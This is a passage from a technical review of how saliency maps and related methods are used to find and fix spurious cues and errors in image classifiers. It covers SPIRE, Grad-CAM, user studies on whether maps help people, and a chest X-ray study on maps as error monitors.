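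SpRAy compares maps pixel by pixel, so a cue's position affects how the maps are grouped. Hinns and Martens (2025) argue in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that a watermark whose position varies would produce several groups instead of one. The horse tags fit this, since upright and wide pictures ended up in separate groups. A wetland would be even harder to group, because it fills whatever part of the frame the bird does not. Delzer and Bender suggest grouping importance scores from a deeper layer, where separate feature maps may respond to a texture and a colour that share the same pixels. Even so, SpRAy struggled in their tests when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the usual link between cue and class.

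### Tables of named regions

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by giving each region a name. Their Segment Attribution Tables combine a saliency map A with masks from a program that finds and labels parts of a picture. For region i, with a mask M that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and Z pixels in total, the table records the average

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)$$

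The software takes the absolute value of this average, ranks the regions within each photograph, and then combines the results for regions with the same name across photographs, so "water" is one entry wherever it appears. If a photograph lacks a region, it can be left out of that region's average or counted as zero. Counting it as zero makes rare cues look unimportant, so Hinns and Martens report both versions.

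They tested the tables on photographs of six actions, each with a typical setting in training, such as rock walls for climbing. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one that had also seen some actions in unusual settings. For the three actions shown in detail, the second network gave more weight to the person and generally less to the rock, water or sea. But the person was the most important region in only one of the six tables, so the second network still relied heavily on the background.

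In another test, they placed a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. The watermark stood out in the tables once 15% of the zebra photographs had one, which was before it showed up in accuracy. Accuracy on test photographs with and without watermarks stayed similar until the share reached 25%, where the difference was 3.6 points. At the extreme, the network called everything with a watermark a zebra and everything else a horse, and the difference was 50 points.

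However, that warning depended on a good guess, because the researchers had included "watermark" in the list of 12 regions they gave the labelling program to find. The program can also choose its own names, but it may miss a cue that nobody would think of as an object, such as blue padding.

Averages also favour small regions. Suppose a watermark of 400 pixels has a total saliency of 20, and a lake of 20,000 pixels has a total of 200. The watermark's average is 0.05 and the lake's is 0.01, so the watermark ranks higher even though the lake contributed ten times as much. The tables also record totals, which an investigator who suspects a background should use. The investigator should also keep the sign of the saliency values, because absolute values make a region that counted against the wrong class look the same as one that counted for it.

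### Removing an object from many photographs

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) look for repeated errors without using saliency maps. Their method, SPIRE, takes photographs that contain two kinds of object, removes one kind, and counts how often this changes the network's prediction about the other. They used COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and a ResNet-18 that labels every kind of object it detects.

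Covering the people with grey boxes in photographs that showed both a person and a tennis racket changed the network's answer for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. The boxes themselves could confuse the network, but results on unaltered photographs also suggest that it uses people as a cue for rackets. It detected 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and only 41.2% in those without.

Plumb and colleagues also show how a map can mislead here. In one photograph, an input gradient map made it look as though the network was ignoring the player. But the network no longer detected the racket when the player was removed, and it still reported a racket when only the racket was removed. An investigator who trusted the map would have wrongly ruled out the player as the cause.

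Counting which objects appear together in the training data is no substitute for testing the network. SPIRE checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which removing one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these pairs would be hard to guess from the training data. People were no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest of the collection, yet the network relied on them to detect toothbrushes. It also treated a cat as evidence that no tie was present. In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately made pairs of objects appear together, but 5 of 13 networks showed little sign of using the link.

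The same comparison on unaltered photographs can show whether the jay's error is part of a failure mode. If the network gets a share p₁ of n₁ jays in wetlands wrong, and a share p₂ of n₂ jays elsewhere, the difference is roughly

$$(p_1-p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If the classifier mislabels 18 of 40 jays in wetlands and 12 of 160 elsewhere, the error rates are 45% and 7.5%, a difference of 37.5 points, give or take 16. The photographs should be new, because a group chosen for its many errors will have a high error rate in the original photographs even if chance put the errors there. It also matters how many of the 18 errors were "little blue heron", since jays in wetlands may be harder to recognise simply because they are smaller in the frame.

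To repair the network, SPIRE adds edited photographs to the training set until the cue no longer helps. In a simple case with 200 photographs, 90 might show both a racket and a person, 90 neither, and 10 each just one of them. Adding 80 edited photographs to each of the two small groups brings all four groups to 90, so the presence of a person no longer helps predict whether there is a racket. Plumb and colleagues retrained the last layer on the full COCO collection, where the numbers were less tidy. Average precision, which is higher when a network ranks true detections above false ones, rose from 46.2 to 47.3 when the cues were made uninformative and fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original mix of photographs.

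The gain was much larger for a network that distinguished runways from streets. Before the repair, removing the aeroplanes changed its answer for half of the runway photographs. The repair raised its average precision from 48.9 to 83.2 when aeroplanes were made uninformative as a cue.

Delzer and Bender compared five kinds of repair on small datasets with very strong cues. Those based on explanations generally did better, and the most consistent one added edited images to the training data. But so few images lacked the usual link that the researchers could not reliably choose settings or tell which repaired network was best. Repairing the heron class would pose the same difficulty if nearly all the available herons were standing in water.

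### The doctor and nurse classifier

The Grad-CAM paper gives an early example of using a saliency map to find and repair an error. A VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine but scored only 82% on the test set.

The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had also labelled several female doctors "nurse" and several male nurses "doctor". The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, which left about 55 female doctors and 17 male nurses.

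They added more of both, kept the number of images per class the same, and trained the network again. Its test accuracy rose to 90%. In the examples they show, the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

By this count, gender was a useful cue in training, because a classifier that used gender alone would be right on 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses in the training images, or 85.5% overall. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, it would be right half the time. If the test set was close to that balanced, a network that scored 82% must also have used other cues, such as clothing.

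It is less clear how much the map contributed. Anybody who sorted the errors by the person in the picture could already have seen the link to gender. The map showed that the face and hair mattered, but age, glasses and headwear are visible in the same area, so the evidence that gender was the likely feature came only from the errors and the count.

Accuracy may have risen because the new images showed more varied clothes and settings or were clearer, rather than because they changed the proportions of men and women. Retraining a second network with the same number of new images but the old proportions would test this. Reporting the accuracy for female doctors and male nurses separately would show whether the gain came from the people the first network had misclassified. The gain is also less certain if the test set is small, since a rise from 82% to 90% has a margin of error of nearly 10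 points either way with 100 photographs and about 3 points with 1,000.

To measure how much the maps help, researchers could give two groups the errors and the training images, but give only one group the maps. If both groups found the imbalance equally often and equally fast, the maps would have added little to the diagnosis, even if they had highlighted exactly the right place.

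## How well people and monitors find errors with maps

Many researchers have compared people who see saliency maps with people who don't, but few of these experiments resemble diagnosing a known error. Someone diagnosing an error knows the predicted and true classes and wants to find the cause. In many experiments, people instead guess the network's prediction. In others, they see the prediction but not the true class and decide whether the prediction is right, as a doctor might when reading a scan with a classifier's help.

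A saliency map can help explain an error without helping anyone find it. Suppose a classifier labels 100 wetland photographs "little blue heron", of which 95 show herons and 5 show jays, and the water is bright in all 100 maps. The maps give someone who already knows which five labels are wrong a good clue to the cause, but they don't help anyone find those five, because the maps for the correct labels look the same.

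### Guessing the network's answer

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the classifier's answer from five class names. The other four names came at random from the rest of ImageNet. Some workers also saw five maps: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of the image that best preserves the network's output. The three Extremal Perturbation maps left 20%, 40% and 50% of the photograph visible and blacked out the rest.

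In the first experiment, nine workers judged each of 200 photographs, with maps for half of the photographs and without maps for the rest. They picked the right answer 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Most of the workers took part in both conditions, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter experiment with 200 new photographs. Every photograph appeared in both conditions, but no worker could take part in both. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. The differences in both experiments were statistically significant. Altogether, 150 workers gave 3,800 answers.

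Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their apparent cause.

| Apparent cause of the error | First experiment, maps | First experiment, no maps | Second experiment, maps | Second experiment, no maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 77% | 76% | 57% | 52% |
| It chose another object in the photograph | 83% | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 71% | 87% | 66% | 84% |
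| The setting suggested the wrong class | 54% | 75% | 41% | 59% |
| The label was wrong | 71% | 78% | 67% | 77% |

Maps significantly lowered accuracy for look-alike classes and for errors caused by the setting, such as "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. The small gains in the first two rows could be chance, and each condition had only five or six photographs with wrong labels. Look-alike classes made up 112 of the 200 photographs in the second experiment and accounted for about 95% of the net loss. In the first experiment, the group without maps happened to get more photographs of look-alike classes (47 against 28), which were the easiest to guess without maps, but the gap would still have been about 8 points if both groups had had the combined mix of all 200 photographs.

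The random wrong options probably made the maps look worse than they are. A worker who knows that a photograph shows a red fox can choose "kit fox" over four unrelated names without any map, so maps can add little and may even distract. The workers also had to interpret five maps at once and may have missed a useful one. They were members of the public with no training in reading maps, and none of the maps contrasted the wrong class with the true one. The experiments are good evidence that showing lay people a page of heatmaps doesn't make a classifier's mistakes easier to guess, but much weaker evidence about whether maps help an investigator who already knows the classifier's wrong answer.

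Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, kept participants from using class names as a shortcut by showing only two classes at a time. In each of three rounds, the 1,150 participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, and most groups also saw a map for each photograph. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without maps. The experiment had three tasks. In the first, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that differ in details such as their veins. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers were wrong. The table gives the accuracy of the participants' predictions, averaged over the three rounds. The classifier-free map marks whatever stands out in the photograph.

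| Task | No map | Classifier-free map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% | 74% |
| Two leaf families | 75% | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 54% | 56% |

Grad-CAM helped people a great deal with the background cue, but none of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this was because the maps showed where the evidence was but not what it was. By their measure, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. But there were only three tasks, so other differences between them could also explain this. Maps that did better on the deletion test were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful.

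Both studies found that maps don't help people understand confusions between similar classes, but their results for backgrounds differ. One likely reason is that the participants who learned about the huskies saw the same cue in one map after another, while Shen and Huang's workers saw photographs from across ImageNet, where each background error had its own cue. An investigator who suspects that a background is causing errors should therefore look at many maps for the same wrong class, as in the searches for failure modes.

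### Rating maps of known errors

The Grad-CAM paper reports two user studies with more favourable results. In one, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained two kinds of object, drew a map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which object the map was for. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so accuracy with Guided Grad-CAM was only 11 points above chance. The students who saw Xie and colleagues' contrastive maps did much better on a similar task, although the photographs were different.

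In the other study, 54 workers saw maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, the weaker network, for the same photograph. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly better) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly better). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could pick out the stronger network, but both networks had classified every photograph correctly, so the study did not directly test whether maps help people find errors. Guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the trained weights, yet workers still favored VGG-16 when shown them, so they may have preferred it partly because its maps were clearer.

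In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) used a task closer to diagnosing a known error. They showed people misclassified photographs of animals with the maps for the true and predicted classes, and asked whether the maps justified the mistake. Each survey had 20 to 25 participants, who knew some machine learning but had not worked with explanation methods. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), average ratings for the nine methods ranged from 3.11 to 3.38, with Grad-CAM at 3.22.

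This is weak support for the claim that unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations, since a rating of 3 means neither agreement nor disagreement. The survey also included no maps for unrelated classes, so it can't show how high a meaningless map would have scored. In a separate survey, participants picked the true class's map out of four 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM and 22.2% of the time with integrated gradients, compared with 25% for guessing. Since people often failed to recognise the map for the right class, their opinion that a map justifies an error is weak evidence.

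### Judging an answer without the true label

People who don't know the true class tend to accept the network's answer whether or not it is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph and a map without naming the predicted class, and asked whether the prediction seemed correct. Leaving out the label kept participants from relying on it, as they had in Adebayo and colleagues' study of animal classifiers. With Grad-CAM maps, 50 participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions on bird photographs and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

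The gap on birds is too small to be very useful. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, the predictions these participants accepted would be right about 81% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence for what one already believes. But every participant saw a map, so the experiment can't show how much the maps increased that tendency.

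In a harder task, participants saw maps for four unnamed classes and had to choose the correct class. They were right 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 26.4% of the time when it had not, which is about the same as guessing. For ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%, and telling participants the name of the true class lowered both slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may have drawn attention to maps that outlined the object well, even though a good outline is a poor guide to what the network used.

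Participants also struggled to identify the class the network had predicted. For misclassified birds, they chose the right map 53.6% of the time with Grad-CAM and 30.0% with a BagNet. A BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so the heatmaps contained the answer, but people can't add up colours by eye. Printing the totals beside the maps would let an investigator identify the predicted class.

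Confidence scores help more reliably than maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34 had labeled photographs correctly. The photographs included natural images and images altered to fool the network. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

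| Shown with the label | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a classifier-free heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped people more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, both Extremal Perturbation and similar photographs made people significantly less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues did find that heatmaps helped when they left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest to match ordinary ImageNet. Accuracy was then 84.8% when people saw only the classifier's confidence and up to 88.8% with a heatmap. But the heatmap made without the classifier brought a similar gain, so the heatmaps may have helped by pointing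 out the main object. In a smaller test with 11 AI experts, similar photographs again helped more than Grad-CAM.

More recent work also finds that explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (April 2026) had 27 people choose the missing panel of a pattern in visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either an occlusion heatmap or written text. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence didn't change significantly when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

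In a second experiment with 100 people, the AI was wrong on four out of ten puzzles. People who saw its probabilities for each option rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. Each group had 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for this difference. People who saw heatmaps were not significantly more or less accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer. Solving puzzles is a different task from recognising photographs, so this is only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

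Results from medicine are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, cites a test of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when SmoothGrad maps were added. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were changes for the worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants saw a heatmap first and then the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was correct, their accuracy had improved significantly by the end, but it is unclear how much the heatmap contributed because they had also seen the diagnosis.

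The most favourable medical result comes from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), in which three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. They always read the scans without maps first, so the second look may explain some of the gain. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) rated saliency maps the least effective of the explanations they tried. One objected that a map shows where the system is looking but not how confident it is.

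### Maps as automatic error detectors

A monitor is software that watches a classifier in use and warns when an answer is probably wrong. It doesn't have the true label, but it can compute a map for every answer and compare thousands of them. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested in November whether this detects errors better than the classifier's own confidence does.

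They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital in the United States. They then tested both networks on 25,554 other X-rays from the same hospital, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi that share one dataset and are counted as one site. Each network checked each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and made 303,768 decisions in total. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms, so a good monitor would have had many errors to catch.

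Chapagai and colleagues gave each map a score called anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the saliency inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image covered by the chest region}}$$

If the chest region covers 60% of the X-ray and contains 93% of the saliency, E is 0.93/0.60, or 1.55. Saliency spread evenly over the image gives an E of 1. A low score was meant to reveal answers based on something outside the chest, such as a marker in the corner.

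The rival score was the margin, which here means the distance between a finding's logit and the threshold for reporting it. To compare the two, Chapagai and colleagues used the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. They also fitted a combined score on half of the NIH test patients,

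$$s = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 m + \beta_2 g + \beta_3 E)$$

where σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, m is the size of the margin, and g is the difference between the network's answers for the X-ray and its mirror image. They compared this with the same formula without E. The table gives the results for reported findings.

| Site | Enrichment alone, DenseNet | Margin alone, DenseNet | Change from adding enrichment, DenseNet | Change from adding enrichment, transformer |
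|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 | +0.002 |

The largest gain was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. The margin was far from perfect but clearly more useful than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every finding.

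For the DenseNet, the relation between enrichment and correctness also reversed between hospitals. After the formula accounted for the other two scores, NIH findings with more saliency inside the chest were slightly more often wrong, so enrichment got a negative weight of −0.071. In Hanoi, findings with more saliency inside the chest were more often right, so the NIH formula pushed the score in the wrong direction. Refitting the formula on the Hanoi data gave enrichment a positive weight of 0.348, but even this brought no clear improvement. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM.

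Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart fall almost entirely inside the chest and maps for another finding spread more widely. If the heart findings are usually false alarms at one hospital and usually right at another, the overall relation reverses even though enrichment predicts nothing within either finding. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the DenseNet's enrichment was typically close to useless at NIH and Hanoi (medians of 0.51 and 0.53). The NIH labels were also less reliable than the Hanoi labels. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels.

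The score failed mainly because the evidence for false alarms was also inside the chest. For the DenseNet, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong reports. Its maps are the class score broken down by location, as in any network that averages its last feature maps, so a confident false alarm comes with a strong map. Measuring whether the saliency falls on the lesion itself might work better, but a monitor has no outline of the lesion to compare it with. Chapagai and colleagues tested only this way of scoring a map, and others, such as measuring disagreement between methods, might be more informative.

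Maps were somewhat more useful for findings the networks had missed. A missed finding tended to have more saliency inside the chest than an absent one, probably because the network had some evidence for it but not enough to pass the threshold. The margin already identified most of these near misses. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the formula with labels from each new site, adding enrichment produced gains of 0.024 to 0.052 in three of four cases, but they think those labels would be better used to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores.

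### What this means for someone studying known errors

The chest study shows that a monitor can't tell right answers from wrong ones by how much of the saliency lies in the chest. Maps may still help explain an error. An investigator who knows the true label can draw the contrastive map, change the suspected cue, and compare the error with correct answers. Chapagai and colleagues tested none of these steps, and no radiologists read the maps.

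According to the study, people shouldn't doubt that an answer was wrong just because its map looks sensible. They should also check any rule learned from one set of errors, such as "mistakes have scattered maps", against correct answers and again on images from any new source.

Some errors have causes that no map of the image can show. The DenseNet detected 0.8% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at NIH. It still ranked patients with edema well above most others, but the threshold set at NIH was wrong for Stanford. Checking the logits would have revealed this quickly, whereas an investigator who studied only the maps of the missed cases could spend a long time looking for a visual cause.

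There is little direct evidence about AI experts, who took part in only four of the 68 user studies reviewed in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024). Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 55% found that maps helped in at least one condition, 30% that they made things worse, and 70% that they had no effect. These figures overlap because many studies reported more than one of these results. The evidence was most favourable for detecting biases such as background cues. Maps did not help in the three studies where people had to understand why a network misclassified images, which include those by Shen and Huang and by Colin and colleagues.

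Müller also describes interviews in which professional developers said maps helped them form and test ideas about which features a network used. But some settled on a fault after seeing a few examples and stopped looking for others.
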